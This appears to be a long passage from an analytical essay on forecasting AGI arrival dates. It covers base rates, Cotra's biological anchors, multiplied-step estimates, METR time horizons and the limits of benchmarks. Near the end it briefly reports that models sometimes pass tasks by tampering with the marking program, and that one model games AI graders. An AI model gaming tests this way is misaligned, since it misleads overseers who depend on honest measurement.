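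Nobody can check the longer forecasts directly either, because no AGI forecast has yet resolved, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Another reason for caution is that skill at one type of forecasting question doesn't automatically carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People may not have the same weakness.

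The panel's record is therefore a reason to think its 15% chance of AGI in the next ten years is too low, but it doesn't show by how much, because most of the panel's known errors were in forecasts of test scores and revenue, which are very different from AGI as the panel defines it.

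## Base rates and models built on computing power

A forecaster can estimate the chance that researchers will build AGI in the next ten years using only the length of time they have been trying. This estimate, called a base rate, ignores benchmarks, famous experts and the newest systems, and it shows how far that other evidence has to move a forecast. A second family of models also estimates how much computing power AGI requires and when developers will be able to afford it.

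### Seventy years without success

The simplest base rate comes from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and before the first trial every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

For a given *p*, the chance of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*N* + 1), and for *N* + *n* failures it is 1/(*N* + *n* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of *n* more failures after *N* failures, which is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1). The chance of success within *n* more years is therefore 1 − (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1).

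AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so *N* is 70 at the end of 2026. The rule then gives a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 16% by the end of 2040.

The assumption behind these figures is unreasonable, though the figures themselves look reasonable. Anyone who had used the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon's forecast of twenty years.

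In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) replaced the 50% with a more plausible first-year chance of 1 in *X*. The formula becomes 1 − (*N* + *X* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *X* − 1), and setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

| Chance in the first year, 1956 | AGI within the first ten years | By the end of 2036, if none by the end of 2026 | By the end of 2040, if none by the end of 2026 |
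|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% | 16% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The lack of AGI so far is weak evidence that it is still far away. Seventy years of failure should change the mind of someone who expected AGI almost at once, but it should barely affect someone who started with a 1 in 300 chance per year, whose ten-year forecast falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%. As Davidson points out, people who give AGI a very low chance today must have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries.

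### What counts as a trial

Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To choose a first-year chance, he looked at comparable efforts, such as a serious scientific field trying to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle, and acknowledged that the choice was highly subjective.

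Davidson also questioned whether years are the right thing to count. Ten more years add only 14% to the 70 already spent, but if the number of researchers doubles every decade, the next decade will contain as much work as all the earlier ones combined. He therefore tried counting each percentage increase in total researcher-years as a trial, and then each percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036.

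| What Davidson counted | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are the chances of AGI arriving between 2021 and the end of 2036. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each of the three counts a weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version under which the absence of AGI by 2020 was surprising. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

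Six of those sixteen years have now passed. If Davidson's 8% was spread evenly over all sixteen, about 5% remains between now and the end of 2036, and a similar calculation gives about 6% by 2040. Davidson didn't publish these two figures.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a plain-language guide to the report, called the approach useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" for AGI was. Davidson answers that research doesn't have to consist of real trials. The method amounts to a probability distribution over the total time, labour or computing power that AGI will require, and he argues that other reasonable distributions would give similar results. He also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The 2036 figure hardly changed, because he made no assumption about how many of those achievements researchers had already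 made. That number was also the most important unknown in the model of Winston's breakthroughs.

Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had received only yearly figures on researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. Actual forecasters know more than that, but to move from 5% to 50%, they need evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

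### From the brain to a date

Davidson did not directly estimate how difficult AGI is. Cotra (2020) had already tried to do so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation developers would need to train a transformative model using 2020 methods, and when they could afford it.

Cotra began with the human brain, which she took to perform the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so the model would need ten times as many operations per second. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She used this ratio to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

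She then calculated training compute by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points rises with the number of parameters. The seconds per data point, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, are how long a model must work before a developer can tell whether a change to it has helped. This takes about a second when the model is predicting the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a research project. Cotra thought any horizon length from one second to several years was plausible, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

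The training compute estimate depends heavily on how long each data point is assumed to last. According to a commenter on Cotra (2022), *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's median model needs 22 trillion data points. At 10^16 FLOP per second, training would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP if each data point lasted a second and 2 × 10^34 if each lasted a day.

Cotra used six "anchors", each a different comparison with biology, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

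| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of work | About 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Below the medium horizon | 10% |
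| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, learning from hours or days of work | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years of work | About 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra treated the typical ancestor as a tiny worm. About 10^21 such animals, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, together perform 10^25 FLOP per second, and they evolved for about 10^16 seconds. She thought engineers could very likely match this process with the same amount of computation or less, because natural selection was wasteful in ways they could avoid.

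Cotra lowered the probability that training a transformative model would take less than 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she reasoned that if a little more computation had been enough, some company would probably have bought it already.

The date then depended on three trends. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. She expected developers to spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025 and to double that amount every two years until 2040. After that, spending would grow more slowly, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

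Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives an 8% chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

### The revision to 2040

Two years later, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She now gave transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 and nothing else has changed, her figures imply about a 28% chance by 2036 and 44% by 2040.

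Cotra's most important reason for the ten-year shift was that she had adopted a less demanding milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of AI research, because AI would then improve so quickly that it could soon automate the rest.

The lower bar also changed her view of training. She had thought a transformative model would need to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require long training horizons. A model that only writes code and runs experiments could probably learn from short ones. Some developments since 2020 pointed toward a later date, such as the slow arrival of commercial products built on language models.

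A commenter pointed out that Cotra's probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising fast from a low level and couldn't keep rising that fast. If the boom ended without transformative AI, each later year would bring less new computation and a smaller chance of success. Another commenter observed that she hadn't modelled regulation, so a long coordinated slowdown would make all these dates too early.

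### Predicted and measured growth

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecasts with figures that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, collected between 2020 and 2025. The useful quantity is effective compute, the computation developers use multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer with twice the hardware and twice the algorithmic efficiency has four times the effective compute.

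Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of prices and spending were fairly close. The large error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%.

Cotra had warned that she knew least about this input. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on general ability. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

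The table shows how much this matters by giving the year in which effective compute would reach each of several anchors if it grew at a constant rate from mid-2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, used about 10^23 FLOP. The 10^35 row represents a medium horizon.

| Effective compute | At the expected 3.6-fold a year | At the measured 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (human lifetime) | 2028 | 2024 |
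| 10^31 (short horizon) | 2035 | 2028 |
| 10^35 (medium horizon) | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^38 (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2053 | 2038 |

The faster rate moves the middle of Cotra's range ten years earlier. But the later dates in that column aren't believable, because reaching the evolution anchor by 2038 would require several billion times the computation used for GPT-3, even with better algorithms. Power, chips and money would run short well before then.

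At the measured rate, effective compute passed 10^27 in 2024 without producing a transformative model, which is some evidence against the lowest anchor. Cotra had expected this and gave that anchor a weight of only 5%.

More elaborate models have moved in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson published a new version in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up its own development and had a median of 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into that version in 2025 and got 2030. A model by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, uses the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, instead of comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

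Growth in computing power alone has been steadier than the forecasts built on it. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, cites Epoch AI's 2023 estimate that the computation behind leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010; the newer figures put it at 3.6-fold. This difference matters much less than the correction for algorithms.

Choosing the inputs well is harder than it looks in hindsight. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about several of the trends used in Cotra's model, and Hadshar ran the model with their answers.

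| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 |

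The superforecasters came closer on algorithms, although their question was about image recognition. But they badly underestimated spending. By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more, by Epoch AI's estimate, than they had forecast for the end of 2024. Their inputs give a 3% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030 and 20% by 2050.

When asked directly, the superforecasters gave even lower odds. The question defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15% growth in world output, and they gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070. They also gave such growth a 3% chance by 2100. These estimates can't both be right, because the probability can't fall as the period gets longer.

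Models based on computing power have produced median arrival dates from 2030 to about 2090, depending on who supplied the growth rates. Sarma and colleagues report that these models now centre on the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test the models as rigorously as climate models are tested, by challenging their assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens.

### Whether the method was sound

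Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about human extinction, rejected the method. He didn't believe forecasters could use the brain or evolution to work out how much computation a machine needs. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of engine power would have produced an aeroplane in 1900 without the right design.

The challenge quoted in *Bio Anchors*, an online index of writing on the debate, turns this objection into a test. The task is to write a program that plays Go at a professional level using only the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. AlphaGo appeared about ten years after those methods, and at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, ten years of progress is equivalent to roughly that much extra hardware. If the program is impossible to build, then either algorithms improve much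 faster than she assumed or more hardware can't substitute for better algorithms at all. The measured threefold gain per year supports the first explanation, since over ten years it would be equivalent to about 59,000 times the hardware. Nobody knows whether even that much hardware would have been enough with the methods of 2006.

Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no new approach of the type Yudkowsky described had appeared, and that larger training runs were still bringing predictable gains. But Yudkowsky had also argued that 2050 was too late in any case, because researchers would find better methods before then if existing ones took that long. His view of the date currently looks closer to the truth than Cotra's 2020 forecast.

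The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate biology obscured the model's reliance on a simple assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computation. Astral Codex Ten replied that the model is still useful because it estimates when that will happen. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be a passing remark that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* likewise noted that she had put most of her effort into the anchors and little into the three trends.

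Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered single values for the trends. If she had used a range for each, the model would have given some weight to very fast algorithmic progress, and therefore to an early date. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

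In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's former colleague Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the model but still found it useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates. The evolution anchor is the clearest example, since it offers a rough upper limit on how much computation could be necessary. Even that limit is uncertain, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

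### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a far lower figure by listing everything that would have to go right. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won several prizes in forecasting competitions, and both expected AI to change the world.

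Their milestone is very demanding because it requires machines to be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour and on a large enough scale to transform the economy. A machine as intelligent as a person wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
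| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
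| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a worm with only 302 neurons to show how hard the software might be. Scientists had mapped every connection between the neurons, but after a decade of work, a project to simulate the worm couldn't get it to crawl or eat. The paper also lists dozens of failed forecasts of self-driving cars. These examples are good evidence that early progress can mislead people, but many tasks, such as writing code, don't require a machine to copy an animal or drive safely in traffic.

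The lowest probability, 16% for running costs, depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They also estimated that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. If Cotra's figure is right, most of that gap disappears and the step becomes quite likely.

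Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and predicted they would struggle to get above 10%. The next table changes a few values at a time. Each change carries over to the rows below, except where the table returns to the original estimates.

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.4% |
| Original estimates, but nothing derails progress | 1.1% |
| Original estimates, but 80% for running costs | 2.0% |
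| Also 95% for algorithms and 90% for faster learning | 7.1% |
| Also 80% for chips and power | 12% |
| Also remove robots, so that only cognitive work counts | 21% |
| Also assume that nothing derails progress | 55% |

No single change brings the result close to the judges' range, so disputing one step weakens the estimate less than a critic might expect. Greater optimism about several steps does bring it into that range, and dropping the requirement for robots, which most definitions of AGI don't include, raises it further. Ten steps at 80% each, for example, give 11%.

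Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier successes into account, and people tend to forget how much those successes should change their estimates. Suppose there are five technical steps and two equally likely worlds, one where AI is fairly easy and each step has a 90% chance of success, and one where it is hard and each step has a 30% chance. The average for any one step is 60%, and multiplying five of those gives about 8%. But the true chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because success at the first step is evidence of the easy world, which raises the chance of the second step to 75% and of later steps still further.

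Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism. They say their figures for cheap chips and new factories would have been substantially lower if they hadn't assumed success at the earlier steps. They also argue that success makes some later steps harder, since a government that sees a rival about to build AGI has more reason to regulate or go to war. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their sizes are guesses. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. For example, a model may not need to learn a trade as fast as a person does, because it has to learn it only once and its owner can then run as many copies as the available computers allow.

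## Extrapolating measured progress

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess how likely each step towards AGI was. Other forecasters measure how fast AI systems' abilities are growing and extend the trend until it reaches something that might be AGI. The measure they use most is the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. By September 2026 it had reached about a working week. If it keeps doubling roughly every four months, it will reach a working year in 2028.

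### How METR measures a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

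METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. The suite it used until the autumn of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measured time for 29% of these tasks and uses an expert's value instead.

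METR then gives each model six attempts at every task and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. To these results it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it equals ln 4, or about 1.39. The two horizons are therefore 1.39/*β* doublings apart.

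The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is about 11 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, so the slope *β* is about 0.4. At that slope, the model has a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

Toby Ord asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) whether a model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap for Opus 4.5 is much wider, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share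 of tasks a model can do more than its chance of succeeding on any one of them, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
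| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Most of these figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is less certain than the others because it is taken from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats it from a news report. METR had also added much longer tasks by then, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the human completion times for those tasks as estimates. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table may already be out of date.

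The doubling time depends on which years the analyst includes. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days for the full series and 89 days since 2024. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so a few models strongly affect the 89-day figure. The November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

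The endpoints in the table provide a rough check. The increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to a 40-hour week is 600-fold, or 9.2 doublings in about 42 months, which is one every four and a half months. Between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the doubling time was four months.

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. A fall of 20% is about a third of a doubling, so it delays an extrapolated date by five or six weeks if the doubling time is four months. Lee's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 dates from April, after the correction.

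### Extending the trend to months and years

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The current horizon of 12 hours must double log₂(167/12) = 3.8 times to reach a working month and 7.4 times to reach a working year. At four months per doubling, that would take 15 months and 30 months.

In May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. From there, a horizon of one working month is 5.7 doublings away, and one working year is 9.3.

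| Starting point | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 4 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 7 months | Late 2027 | End of 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, spring 2026 | 4 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
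| 3.1 hours at 80%, spring 2026 | 7 months | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date only 10 to 15 months later, because exponential growth soon closes a fixed gap. The choice of doubling time affects the date more, especially for the longest tasks.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes a similar projection from two trends, one starting in 2019 and the other in 2023. It repeats the fit 10,000 times with different samples of models to get a range of dates. It cautions that this range excludes uncertainty about the tasks themselves, and that a crossing date is not a forecast of when AI will replace a product.

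Progress has so far been faster than the slower trend predicted. At the start of 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast in January and wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that it already felt much too conservative. The reported figure for September is twice what the slower trend implied for December. This is a reason not to treat a seven-month doubling time as the safe assumption, though one year of faster growth doesn't show that the fast trend will last until 2028.

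### What horizon would amount to AGI

There is no agreed time horizon, in hours, at which a system becomes an AGI. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive have to choose a threshold, and their choices vary widely. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* criticized people in 2025 for reading METR's first paper as a forecast of AGI within five years. The paper had forecast only that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks by then.

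A working year is a reasonable candidate, if it applies to all cognitive work. Few jobs contain a single task that takes longer, and people usually split bigger projects among themselves. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. To complete a year-long task, a system would therefore have to build on its own earlier work for the equivalent of a year, which would require much of what people mean by learning on the job.

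An AI that could complete software tasks that take a person a working year would still fall well short of this. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its timings reflect what a newly hired contractor can do in eight hours, and an experienced employee who knows the project can do much more in that time. The tasks also come from only a few technical fields and are tidier than most paid work.

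METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The data were weaker, but METR found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

If the slowest field of cognitive work is 100 times behind software and grows at the same rate, it needs 6.6 more doublings. These take about two years and three months at the fast pace and almost four years at the slow one. Adding this time to the working-year dates from early 2026 gives late 2030 to spring 2034 at 50% success, and summer 2031 to summer 2035 at 80%.

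All these dates fall within the next ten years, but they don't give a probability of AGI by the end of 2036 or 2040. That probability depends on how likely the growth is to continue and on whether time horizons are meaningful outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two tests of the second point. METR found that how long people take on video tasks barely predicted whether AI would succeed at them, and an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of office tasks. Where longer tasks aren't harder for AI, a longer time horizon doesn't show much improvement.

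### Epoch's index and the life of a benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, by jointly estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, much as examiners do when students sit different papers. A model can therefore have a score even if it never took some of the tests. However, the points have no natural unit, so nobody can say directly how many of them AGI requires.

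By Epoch AI's count, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, so the match with METR's pace is weaker evidence than a match from independent data would be.

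The index is more useful for seeing whether progress has sped up. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

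Critics suspected that the speed-up was a single jump with Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with this, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Naam attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. That would explain why the growth rate of Epoch AI's industry-wide index has not doubled.

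Single benchmarks can't support a long extrapolation, because models go from failing them to mastering them within a few years. During 2025 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, written by experts in more than 100 fields, it rose from about 5% to 25%. Both gains are evidence of fast progress, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, but scores like these can't rise past 100%. Second Thoughts notes that language models had overtaken people on a test of reading comprehension by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

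Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In ShellBench, a November 2026 test of everyday office and household tasks, one Meta model scored 56% in one harness and 38% in another. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first harness but lost to it in the second. A rise in scores from one year to the next may therefore reflect better harnesses as well as better models.

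Broken benchmark tasks can understate progress by rejecting correct answers or overstate it by accepting wrong ones. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found nearly half the tasks in one popular coding benchmark to be broken. Benchmark tasks can also leak into training data, so that a model reproduces answers it could not have worked out. For this reason, METR keeps many of its tasks private and uses only model providers that agree not to store data from the tests.

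### What the measurements can bear

METR's estimates for the newest models are imprecise because its suite has few long tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, insisted that people should take the warnings about noise literally. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working year in autumn 2027 starting from 66 hours, or around the end of 2028 starting from 5.

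By May, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to claims that Mythos Preview had exceeded the chart's range. He argued that the chart had run out of room only at 50% success and still had plenty at 80% or 95%. He is right, so the 80% series is the better one to extrapolate for now. METR hasn't published a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

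The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Some of the growth after GPT-4 thus required little improvement in ability.

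Their results also support METR in one respect, by showing that the steady improvement does not come from its choice of curve. When they estimated each system's general ability without converting it into hours, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's series. For the strongest systems, their curves and METR's nearly coincide. Nobody knows whether tasks longer than 30 hours follow the same line. The horizon could jump from a week to a year if difficulty levels off as tasks get longer, or stall for years if difficulty rises steeply.

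Measuring a model's horizon also requires judging whether it cheated. Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and several reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. With the slope estimated for Opus 4.5, lowering a model's success rate from 60% to 50% halves its horizon, so re-scoring one run in ten can erase four months of measured progress. These decisions may be getting harder, since Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

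The writer Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of its own peers. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for a professional who knows the project. Naam says the error could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold error that stays constant over the years would delay every date by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the fast pace, but it wouldn't change the doubling time.

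### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin also objects that METR's tasks don't represent work in general, a problem that is harder to answer with a fixed correction. The tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically. They involve no colleagues or rivals, seldom penalise mistakes and rarely require a model to use resources sparingly. Developers can train models most easily on this type of task, so models may improve faster on it than on work in general. METR has reported that models do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

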